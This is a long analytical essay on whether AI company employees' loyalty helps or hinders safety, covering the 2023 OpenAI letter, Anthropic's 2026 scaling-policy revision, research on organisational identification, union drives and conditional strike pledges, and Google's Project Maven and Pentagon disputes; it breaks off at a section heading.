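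The signatories also appealed to the mission, writing that OpenAI's executives had urged the board to resign because this "would best serve our mission", according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They claimed the board had answered that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. They evidently expected this to sound outrageous. But OpenAI's charter puts its duty to humanity first, so the company's survival and its mission could conflict. Somebody loyal only to the charter would have needed to consider whether the directors were right.

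She might still have signed. If OpenAI collapsed, much the same people would build much the same systems at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them, so restoring Altman could look better for humanity. The weakness in this argument is that Microsoft could take over the work only if the staff moved there, as they themselves were threatening to do.

Some employees may also have signed out of fear. Toner has said that employees heard the company would end unless Altman returned with a new board, and that people were afraid to oppose him. A doubtful employee who received the letter after 600 colleagues had signed would have been safer signing it. Her shares might become worthless if the board won, whether or not she signed, but if Altman won, refusing might leave her among a few dozen people who had visibly failed to support him. The last hundred signatures are therefore poor evidence of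 what those people believed.

For these reasons, the 97% figure does not show which motive mattered most. Sutskever's change of mind is more revealing. He had concluded over many months that Altman should not run OpenAI, and he voted to remove him. Then, by his own account, he signed the employees' letter to keep the company from being destroyed. His loyalty to the company overcame his considered judgment about its leader, although he might not accept that description, since he told the jury that OpenAI's mission "is larger than the structure".

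The staff showed that they could reverse a decision by threatening to leave together. It helped that leaving would have been unusually easy, since a rich company had offered to hire them all. An employee who wants to stop a dangerous release would rarely get such an offer, because a competitor has little reason to hire a whole workforce to slow AI down.

### Fear of AI as a reason to build it

Companies benefit from their employees' convictions even when there is no crisis. Alexander and his critics disagreed about the ethics of "better us than a rival", but believing it changes how employees respond to bad news.

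In the earlier example, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful company wins and 20% if the careless one does, so a win by the careful company lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. If new experiments showed that AI was twice as dangerous as everyone thought, the figures would become 20% and 40%, and the careful company's win would lower the risk by 20 points. An employee who reasons this way should work harder after a frightening test result, although an outsider might expect it to make her stop.

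Her reasoning would fail if her company were no more careful than the others, because then it wouldn't matter for safety which one won. But she is badly placed to judge this, because she has watched her own colleagues agonise over decisions and knows the competition mostly by reputation.

The belief also lowers the standard she applies. If her company rates 80 out of 100 for caution and its nearest competitor rates 50, her company can fall to 51 and still be the best place for a worried researcher to work. Her reasons for joining don't include a point at which she should leave.

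### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is a test of this view, because the company loosened a promise that many of its employees had cited with pride. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to apply the required safeguards. A later version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

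The 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes some promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions match theirs.

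Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in situations the promises don't cover, but it does not commit to one. People most wanted a commitment for such a race, and if CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead is under a month, it may also be the most likely situation.

One reason Anthropic gave for the change was that its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that the policy's higher levels might require security that no company could achieve alone. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, was blunter in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, saying that "it wouldn't actually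 help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Under the old policy, if staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down, which would have badly hurt the company and, he thought, done little for the public. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed those thresholds. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he did not want to work under that pressure.

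A serious problem with using strict promises to discipline a company is that when a test result would cost it billions, the people running the test have a reason to interpret the result favorably. Loyal employees may do so without noticing. Removing the penalty for a bad result makes it easier to report honestly, but it also leaves the company freer to carry on after an honest report. Letting outsiders judge the results would address the pressure more directly. Anthropic has begun experimenting with outside review, but Karnofsky says the company made it compulsory only at a very high level of capability, partly because suitable reviewers are hard to find.

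Karnofsky also provides some of the best evidence that the old promises worked. He believes that without them Anthropic would not have defended its models so well against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions, by people seeking help with biological or chemical weapons. The defences needed work from busy teams all over the company, and a published goal helped get that work done. When colleagues proposed weakening a safeguard, somebody would often point out that they would have to explain it in the next public report. So the promises changed what Anthropic did when keeping them took engineering time and annoyed some customers, but the company revised them before they could require a long pause.

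Karnofsky has a personal interest in the question. A commenter on his post was astonished that so few people had mentioned money, given that he stood to become a billionaire through his marriage when Anthropic went public. This is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but it does not refute them.

### How the staff responded

Several employees defended the revision in public, some with regret. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), quotes Sam Bowman, who wrote that Anthropic had misjudged how the political environment would develop, which he found sad, but that the new commitments still had "some heft". Drake Thomas said he had felt something like grief for the spirit of the original, but he thought the new version was better because precise thresholds fixed years in advance had led to poor priorities.

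Thomas was the most critical of the employees Mowshowitz quotes, but he did not threaten to leave. He said the company's staff, including himself, had shown "pretty poor judgement" in making the early policy sound much more ironclad than it was.

Staff also had time to object in private. According to Thomas, they could read early discussion of the new approach from January 2025, and drafts close to the final version were widely visible for at least three months before it came out. Karnofsky mentions an internal debate about whether public goals would motivate people as well as the old commitments had. Any stronger objections made internally would not appear in these public posts.

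Employees who were thinking clearly could have accepted Anthropic's decision to abandon its old policy on the merits, rather than because they put loyalty to the company above loyalty to its promises. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, owns no shares in Anthropic and is one of its harshest critics, also thought the policy was unworkable and that the company was right to abandon it. He still wanted Anthropic to answer for having made the promise.

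Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would find a reason to go ahead almost regardless of the risk, and said he would publicly admit he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at a real sacrifice. The release pause that Anthropic announced on 30 November could become such a case if it lasts. Anthropic announced it nine months after dropping its promise to pause, which gives some support to Karnofsky's claim that the company could still stop without being bound to.

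### Lending the company a good name

Critics were angrier about what employees had said before the revision. Habryka wrote that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses with the sirens. In one written exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy.

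Hubinger says people have misunderstood that reply. He says he was explaining what the policy's limits were and never claimed that Anthropic could not change them. He had also always said that the approach depended on governments turning such policies into law. His words can be read that way, but the critic had asked what Anthropic would actually do, and a reader could easily have come away reassured.

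Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, charged more broadly that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to consider hard rules. Thomas partly agreed. He expected that some critics had been dismissed this way, and said the policy had "definitely played some role" in recruitment, though less than earlier talk that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI.

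Karnofsky responded to a similar complaint, that people had based career decisions on the pledge. He suspected it was partly true, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had relied on it. It is reasonable to want those specifics. Habryka's recollections are detailed, but much of what he recalls took place in private conversations.

People outside a company listen to its safety researchers because the researchers know more than the public and seem likely to leave if things go badly wrong. How much their presence should reassure outsiders depends on how likely they really are to leave in that case. Suppose outsiders think a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a certain researcher is 90% likely to stay if it is careful and 30% likely to stay if it is careless. If she stays, they should become 75% confident that the company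 is careful. But if her shares and friendships make her 80% likely to stay at a careless company, their confidence should rise only to 53%.

Anyone who assumes the first case when the second is true trusts the company much more than its conduct justifies. Outsiders can make this mistake just by overestimating how ready the researcher is to leave, even if she hasn't lied or been wrong about anything.

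Habryka thinks the promises also drew outsiders' effort away from other kinds of pressure. He estimates that around 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety went into plans for conditional commitments and the tests that would trigger them, instead of campaigns to slow AI down directly. Other commenters thought this was too high, and Karnofsky replied that he had seen even less political appetite for an immediate slowdown. If Karnofsky is right, the diverted effort would have achieved little in those campaigns anyway.

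### What psychologists have measured

Psychologists have studied employee loyalty for decades, mostly in ordinary workplaces. They usually measure organisational identification, or how far a person feels at one with her employer. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell (2010) asked whether this identification leads people to do wrong on the employer's behalf, for example by hiding damaging information from the public.

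Across two field studies, Umphress and her colleagues found that employees who identified strongly with their organisation were more willing to act unethically for it when they also believed strongly in returning favours. The researchers suggested that such employees may expect a reward later. This fits an AI company rather well, since an employee with unvested shares has a concrete reason to expect to benefit from helping the company.

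*The Dark Side of Organizational Identification* reviews another explanation: people who identify closely with an organisation experience threats to it as threats to themselves, so they protect its image much as they would their own. An employee who snaps at a critic of her company's safety policy may be doing this, or she may just think the critic is wrong.

In *Unethical pro-organizational behavior and actors' work attitudes, behaviors, and performance*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined 55 studies of 18,074 people. They found a modest correlation of 0.226 between unethical acts on the employer's behalf and helpful work beyond the job description, such as assisting colleagues. This means that one measure accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The most helpful employees are therefore slightly more likely to act unethically for the company, but helpfulness is a weak predictor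 of whether a particular employee will.

Li and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.242 between these acts and negative attitudes to work, which does not seem to fit the theory's picture of a contented, loyal employee. People may feel bad about their jobs after doing something wrong for them, or unhappy workplaces may demand more wrongdoing, but the correlation is not enough to tell which.

Loyalty also affects whether people report wrongdoing by others. In *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff* (2013), Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young ran five studies of how people choose between fairness and loyalty. Those who valued fairness more relative to loyalty were more willing to report unethical behaviour. Getting people to endorse one value or the other also shifted their answers, which is better evidence of cause than a survey can give. But people risk nothing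 by saying they would report someone, while real whistleblowers may lose their careers.

Other research supports Hirschman's more hopeful view of loyalty. Dominic Packer argues in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008) that strongly attached members will dissent from a group's norms when they think those norms harm the group, while weakly attached members are more likely to drift away. For *Psychological Antecedents of Promotive and Prohibitive Voice* (2012), Jian Liang, Crystal Farh and Jiing-Lih Farh surveyed 239 retail employees in China twice. They found that a sense of obligation to improve the organisation best predicted whether employees later offered suggestions, while feeling safe from punishment best predicted whether they gave warnings.

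If AI companies are similar, devoted staff will suggest plenty of better safety tests but may still hesitate to object to a release. A company that wants to hear warnings would need to protect the people who give them, however devoted they are.

These results suggest an answer to the critics, which is that perhaps attachment to a company's values makes people object, while attachment to the company itself keeps them quiet, and the worrying studies have measured the second. Waytz and his colleagues' results fit this explanation if fairness stands for the values and loyalty for the company. Similarly, Sun, Shi and Wang argue in *Re-examine the influence of organizational identification on unethical pro-supervisor behavior* (2022) that identifying with an organisation can make people less willing to do wrong for a supervisor, because the supervisor's interests may conflict with the organisation's.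 Sutskever's memo about Altman would be an example.

The answer is plausible, but the usual measures cannot test it properly because they mix attachment to the company with attachment to its values. *Leadership, religiousness, state ownership of an enterprise and unethical pro-organizational behavior* lists definitions of identification that include a sense of oneness with the organisation and consistency between its values and the employee's own. An Anthropic researcher who loved the 2023 policy could get the same score as one who loved her team.

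Loyalty to a company and loyalty to its stated values would look different only when the company moved away from those values. Researchers would have to measure both loyalties beforehand, then see who objected and who left. Anthropic's staff had drafts of the new policy for at least three months before February 2026, which would have been long enough to survey them.

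## The view that staff need unions and joint pledges

An employee who is loyal to her company's values and willing to say when the company departs from them may still achieve nothing if she acts alone. OpenAI's staff brought back their chief executive in November 2023 by acting together. Advocates of unions and joint pledges want staff to use the same power to enforce promises about safety.

Scott Alexander, who had argued that worried staff should stay, published an essay called *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* in November 2026. The two positions are compatible, because cautious people who stay need a way to make executives listen, and a lone employee's strongest threat is to resign. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What if AI safety employees unionised* called resignation "a nuclear bomb sort of strategy". Strikers, by contrast, keep their bargaining power because they withhold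 their work but intend to return.

### Why one objector achieves so little

Imagine that 300 engineers maintain a company's main model, and that the company would have to delay a release if 100 of them stopped work. Each engineer who stops loses $200,000 in pay and shares, but would give up $500,000 to get the delay. If she expects only 50 others to stop, she keeps working, because she would lose the money without getting the delay. If she expects 150 to stop, she also keeps working, because the delay will happen without her. Stopping makes sense for her only if she thinks she might be the hundredth. Even if all 300 would accept the loss to get the delay, the release could still go ahead on time.

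Some of these engineers hold back because they doubt that enough others will join, and a reliable count of willing colleagues would reassure them. Others hope that somebody else will bear the financial loss, which is harder to fix. Unions have traditionally used strike pay, majority votes and social disapproval to discourage this free-riding. The satisfaction that Hirschman saw in protest is unlikely to make up for losing $200,000.

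Tech workers used to manage quite well without organising. Interviewed in *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (Blanc, 2026), JS Tan, co-author of a book on organising in the industry, recalled that unhappy staff could simply take another job. Employers therefore offered perks and freedom, and often lived up to the progressive values their staff expected. The threat of staff leaving disciplined employers without anyone having to coordinate it. Tan says this discipline weakened from about 2022, when interest rates rose and employers tried to regain power over staff.

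Few of these workers belong to a union. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) cites official American figures showing that 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical occupations are union members, compared with 10% in other occupations.

### A pledge that takes effect only if others sign

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal on LessWrong, describes a pledge for people who would stop work if they knew that enough others would. Signatories promise to stop making models more capable for at least *K* months, but the promise takes effect only once at least *N* employees of every frontier company have signed. They could take a sabbatical or unpaid leave, stage a walkout, or keep coming to work and do only safety research.

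The proposal begins with a survey to find out whether staff would sign any version of the pledge. If enough would, the organisers build a secure website where signatories give their real names and prove where they work. The site keeps the names secret but publishes a running count for each company under a label such as "Org. A". It releases the names only when every company has reached *N* signatures.

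The proposal leaves *N* and *K* open, and *N* is difficult to set. In the example above it should be 100. If the organisers chose 60, 60 engineers would lose $200,000 each and the release would go ahead anyway. If they chose 200, the pledge might never take effect, even though 100 people would have been enough. The right number also depends on the company, since 100 people might be half the researchers at one and a twentieth at another. A percentage would be fairer, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a researcher.

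Requiring *N* at every company makes success much less likely. The proposal lists seven companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek). If each had an independent 70% chance of reaching *N*, the chance that all seven would reach it is about 8%. With only three companies, it is 34%. These figures are somewhat too low, because a rising count at one company would probably encourage people elsewhere. But any company left out could carry on while the others stop. One commenter estimated that the companies he trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff as well.

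The threshold reduces the temptation to leave the walkout to others, because when a company has exactly *N* signatures, anyone who withdraws cancels the whole walkout. But if 30 more people sign than are needed, any one of them can withdraw without affecting it, and up to 30 may quietly do so. The proposal lets people revoke a pledge if their circumstances change, as it probably must. The organisers could close withdrawals when the count nears *N*, although that would frighten off nervous signatories.

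Secrecy is the weakest part of the design. An employee will probably need her work email address to prove where she works, and according to the proposal, every method of checking that address probably carries some risk. A leak would give managers a list of everyone prepared to strike. A company could also tell loyal employees to sign. Their insincere signatures might push the count to *N*, and the website would then publish the names of the sincere signatories, who would be too few to stop anything.

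Even sincere signers may not follow through. The pledge is not a binding contract, so a signer who keeps working suffers only embarrassment, and she may have good reasons to stay. The proposal cites an estimate that about two thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad. A worker on an H-1B visa who loses her job has 60 days to find another sponsor, so a three-month walkout could mean leaving the country. Researchers in China may face consequences that go beyond losing a job.

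The count could be useful even if it never reached *N*, because a promise to give up months of work is better evidence of concern than a signature on an open letter. The proposal's author thinks that even a complete failure would help, by showing governments that they cannot rely on researchers to restrain the industry. That seems too optimistic, since politicians might just as easily conclude that the researchers are not very worried.

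### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to form what would be the first union at a frontier AI company, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The drive began after February 2025, when Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Staff also object to the company's agreements with the American and Israeli militaries.

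*Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes an employee who told WIRED that when they joined, "we really made a big deal about the principles". For the staff seeking a union, loyalty to those principles was a reason to organise.

Carroll (2026) reported in *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise* that the first vote took place in April 2026. Only DeepMind employees who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) took part, and 98% of them backed the bid for recognition. People who have joined a union usually want their employer to recognise it, so the result is weak evidence of their colleagues' views. A company spokesperson correctly pointed out that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted.

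On 5 May the workers asked Google to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite. They wanted Google to end the two militaries' use of its AI, restore the old promise, create an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

Two weeks later the company declined to recognise the unions for bargaining "on pay, hours and holiday", but it offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The offer opened a window of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The Communication Workers Union welcomed the offer in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

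By November the CWU was complaining that management had passed the matter to human resources, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who did not. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot. Google would by law have to respect the result.

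The Central Arbitration Committee first decides whether an application may proceed. It then settles the bargaining unit (the group of workers the union would represent) if the two sides cannot agree on one, according to its *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026). On 1 December Steinhorn said the ballot was still to come and gave no date. A simple majority of votes would be enough to win, and the organisers hope more than half of eligible voters will take part.

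Reports differ on how many people that is. Steinhorn gives 1,200, while Nolan gives around 1,000. The lower figure is better for now, because WIRED saw the application and reported that roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles would qualify. Steinhorn also uses 1,200 for the size of the whole office, which may explain the difference. The Committee will set the exact number if it settles the bargaining unit.

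Winning the ballot might not give staff what they want. According to Steinhorn, Google argues that staff can negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, and not over which contracts to accept. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* seems to support that argument, since it asks for bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays", the subjects that British law guarantees when the Committee orders recognition. Staff would have to persuade Google to discuss anything more.

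They could do so by striking. Their campaign includes plans for "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as the Gemini assistant. British law protects strikes that are mainly about matters such as pay, conditions and duties, so a strike for the right to refuse an assignment looks more likely to be protected than one to end a contract with a foreign army.

The right to refuse would protect an employee's conscience, but it might not change what Google does. If a military project needs 20 people and 200 are qualified, the company can run it until more than 180 refuse. Only people with no objection would work on the project, and those with doubts would no longer see the work. The right would be much stronger if the ethics body learned how many people had refused and could halt a project when the number was high.

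Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, took part in the drive before she resigned over the military contracts and publicly attacked the company's lifelong ban on criticism by former staff. Employees told Steinhorn that the bad publicity may have made management more careful with the organisers, so her departure probably helped her remaining colleagues.

### What American law protects

Most frontier AI companies are American, and the main US law on collective action by employees is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. It protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1962, for example, the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union machinists who had walked out of a bitterly cold workshop. The Act does not cover supervisors, so it probably excludes many senior researchers who manage teams.

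The Act protects people only when they act on their interests as employees, so it may not cover those who object that a product endangers the public. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled that nursing-home staff who had reported excessive heat to a state hotline were unprotected because they had acted out of concern for the patients, not over their own working conditions. By that reasoning, a joint letter calling a new model too dangerous to release would probably be unprotected. Its signatories might say that the model endangers them too, but it would do so only as members of the public.

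Employees who publicly criticise their employer's product also risk dismissal. In a 1953 case, technicians in a dispute with the television station that employed them handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but did not mention the dispute. The Supreme Court allowed the station to dismiss them for disloyalty to their employer.

Staff can strengthen their legal position by tying a safety complaint to their own working conditions, because the law protects complaints about hours and workload more securely than complaints about human extinction. For example, they could write that a deadline forces the testing team to work every weekend and skip half its checks, or demand that nobody be punished for delaying a release. Both concern working conditions as well as danger. Separate whistleblower laws protect some reports of danger.

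The Act would also not protect some forms of the conditional pledge. It protects a full strike but generally not a partial one, in which people accept their pay but refuse some of their duties. Signatories who came to work and did only safety research would therefore be easier to dismiss than those who walked out. Even in a lawful strike, if it is over economic demands, an employer may hire permanent replacements, and the strikers then have to wait for vacancies. That threat is weaker where replacements are scarce.

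Recognition would not give an American union control over releases either. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that a company need not bargain over a decision to close part of its business for economic reasons. Managers can probably also decide to release a model without bargaining over the decision, although they would have to bargain over the release's effects on jobs.

### Would the members want caution?

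Even a powerful union might not use its power for safety. Most unions exist to defend pay and jobs, and the other organising efforts at Google fit that pattern. The union Prospect has won access to Google's British offices and wants a say over pay, flexible working and how the company introduces AI, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). Members of the Alphabet Workers Union in the United States rallied in July for job protections. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reported that many American unions outside the industry see reasons to support AI companies despite the predicted job losses.

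A participant in *Unions for AI safety?*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, said that workers often act over dangers to themselves but much less often over pollution that harms other people. The DeepMind drive is an exception, since it began over harm to people far from London. But it concerns military use, and its supporters may disagree about whether to slow AI research in general. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States seem more worried about extinction than about defence contracts.

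Union members may also want to move faster than their managers. A commenter on *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* doubted that workers would care as much about safety as management. This is plausible at a company whose founders worry about AI and whose staff own shares that gain value with each successful release. If 30% of employees would accept a delay and 70% would not, a union that follows its majority doesn't help the cautious minority, and may ask them to respect a vote against delay. When OpenAI's staff acted together, they sided with the chief executive against the board.

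Supporters can reply that unions have a good record on safety at work. *Unions for AI safety*, the post that started the forum discussion, says that unions often protect people who report violations, which makes it easier to speak up. Even members who want fast progress have reason to support this protection, since any of them might find a fault that a manager would rather ignore. A union could therefore protect objectors well without opposing a release.

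Staff loyalty may determine which companies get unions. The same DeepMind employee described Anthropic's staff as "Dario-pilled", meaning devoted to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, though some there were becoming interested in organising. This is one outsider's view of a competitor, but if it is right, the company that attracts the most safety-minded staff could be among the hardest to unionise. A related concern in the forum discussion was that safety-minded people who move to the company they trust most leave fewer potential allies at other companies. Companies that come to associate safety with obstruction may also stop hiring such people.

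### When AI does more of the work

A strike works because the company needs the workers who stop. Anthropic's own figures suggest it needs its staff for less and less of the work. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated in a September post, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

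Engineers increasingly direct and review what Claude writes, and without that work the 90% it produces is of little use. These figures therefore don't mean that the company could do without 90% of its engineers. When a machine takes over nine of the ten steps in a job, the person who does the tenth can still stop the whole job, and each hour of her work now supports far more output. Liguori argues that systems such as Gemini and Claude need continuous maintenance, so their owners "cannot afford strikes". According to Steinhorn, DeepMind finds its researchers so hard to replace that it has not laid anyone off in years.

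Automation may well give each remaining expert more leverage, but it also lets the company choose who remains. If 40 people on a team of 100 would strike over a broken promise, and the work needs at least 80 people, the strike stops the work. If automation reduces the number needed to ten, the company can choose them from the 60 who would not strike, and the work continues. The company can also afford to pay ten people extraordinarily well.

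The choice is narrower if the remaining work depends on rare knowledge. If only 12 people understand how to train the next model, the company needs at least ten of them, and three would strike, then those three can stop the training. They could also organise much more easily than a workforce of hundreds. But the staff's influence would then depend on the consciences of a very small group, and managers would have strong reason to select its members for loyalty to the company.

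DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want a union before companies can claim that researchers are replaceable. Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) argues that AI has already eroded much of the power that tech workers had a few years ago. Union recognition is slow by comparison. More than seven months after the CWU's members voted, DeepMind's staff still had no date for a ballot, while Claude's estimated share in leading Anthropic's research rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

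## Do staff petitions change decisions, and do the changes last?

AI workers' best-known success is still a 2018 petition by Google employees. It needed no ballot or arbitration committee, and Google's managers gave way about three months after staff learned of the contract they objected to. Later petitions have mostly done worse, and Google has since taken back much of what it conceded. In 2026 DeepMind's staff were trying to use a union to regain a promise first won by the 2018 petition.

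### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google became a subcontractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone video. Many employees did not learn of it until late February 2018. Those who objected petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against future military work, according to Gizmodo (2018). Nearly 4,000 people signed, and about a dozen resigned. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then employed roughly 85,000 people, according to HotHardware's *Google Workers Resign Over Project Maven AI Designed For US Defense Department*, so a little under 5% of the workforce had signed.

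Managers at first defended the contract and told staff it was worth only $9 million, but leaks showed that executives hoped it would lead to $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2019). In May, Gizmodo wrote that the pressure had done little to sway the company. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract. That afternoon the organisers told the signatories in an email that "we demonstrated that employees have a voice", according to Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018).

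A week later Google published its AI principles, which ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). The principles were narrower than the policy against military work that staff had asked for.

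Google's reversal on Project Maven is good evidence that employees can discipline a company. Managers had defended the contract and hoped to expand it, but they changed course soon after the protest, with no obvious commercial reason. Academics and journalists were also criticising Google, so the petition was not the only pressure. But the staff protests were unusually sustained, and reporters relied heavily on employees for information.

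The cost is harder to judge, because Google gave up a small contract and an uncertain chance at much larger ones. If, to use invented figures, 200 of the 4,000 signatories would have quit and each departure cost Google $500,000, the company stood to lose $100 million. That is eleven times the value of the contract, but the larger business would have brought in as much within five months. Managers confident of winning that business might have accepted those departures.

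Google also gave up less than the headlines suggested. It let its Maven contract expire in March 2019 instead of cancelling it, and explained in a blog post that its cloud division "honors its contracts". Jack Shanahan, the general who had led Maven, said the work continued to the end and produced results "we were very pleased with", according to Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon* (2019). Another company then took over, and Google told staff that this company would run some of the Maven work on ordinary Google cloud servers.

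A year after the petition, Google had stopped developing AI for Maven but was renting out computers for it. The programme grew. Palantir, a defence software company, took it over, and its Maven investment has since reached $13 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The employees had changed Google's own work, which was their main demand, but had little effect on what the Pentagon did.

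### How Google dropped the weapons pledge

In October 2018 Google decided not to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. A spokesperson said the company could not be sure that the work would fit its new principles. The spokesperson also said that parts of the contract went beyond Google's government certifications, as quoted in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*. Bloomberg had called Google a long shot for the contract even before the protests, so the company may have given up little by withdrawing.

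By November 2019 Google was seeking work from the Pentagon again. Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told a conference that the Maven decision had been about "a discrete contract" and that Google was eager to do more, though still not on weapons. In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

Then, in February 2025, Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and another executive, James Manyika, wrote on the company's blog that "democracies should lead in AI development", as Fortune (2025) reported. They also cited global competition for leadership in AI. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter to Google that the post didn't mention the change directly and that the closest it came was a vague line about pursuing AI responsibly.

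According to Hassabis, when DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, the agreement provided that no DeepMind technology would be used for "military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes Hassabis saying after the 2025 revision that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel, where many colleagues said they were disappointed.

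Google's weapons pledge outlasted the press coverage of Maven and stayed in place for six years and eight months, a fairly long time for a promise nobody could enforce. But Google may rarely have had to refuse a large offer to keep it, since the company started far behind its rivals in military work. Google had already deleted the pledge, which would have been an obstacle, when the Pentagon asked for its best models.

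### The Pentagon tests Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's existing Pentagon contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted to remove both restrictions. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, and threatened to declare it a "supply chain risk" if it refused.

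On the Thursday, employees of Google and OpenAI were circulating an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their companies' leaders to "stand together" and refuse what Anthropic was refusing. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in, and that this would work only if "none of us know where the others stand". The organisers verified signatures and let people withhold their names.

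Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported more than 160 signatures from Google and 40 from OpenAI that evening. The total had passed 450 when Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* appeared, and was nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web later reported about 800 from Google and 100 from OpenAI. Alphabet employed nearly 200,000 people and OpenAI fewer than 10,000, so about 0.4% of Alphabet's employees and a little over 1% of OpenAI's had signed.

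Like the conditional pledge, the letter was meant to let each side know that the other would hold firm. But it showed only what employees thought, and executives were making the decision. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and the government blacklisted it. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon.

After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months, and business customers had to wonder whether the government would punish them too. Anthropic challenged the designation in court and was still fighting it in May. No company in these cases took a stand that hurt its business more, but the case is poor evidence of staff influence because the executives had set the limits themselves and the signatories of the letter worked elsewhere. Anthropic's own staff may have made its chief executive, Dario Amodei,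 more reluctant to give in, but no public record shows that he planned to do so and changed his mind.

Anthropic had not renounced military work in general either. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the military used Palantir's version of Maven to select targets in the conflict with Iran, with support from Anthropic's model Claude.

### OpenAI's second thoughts

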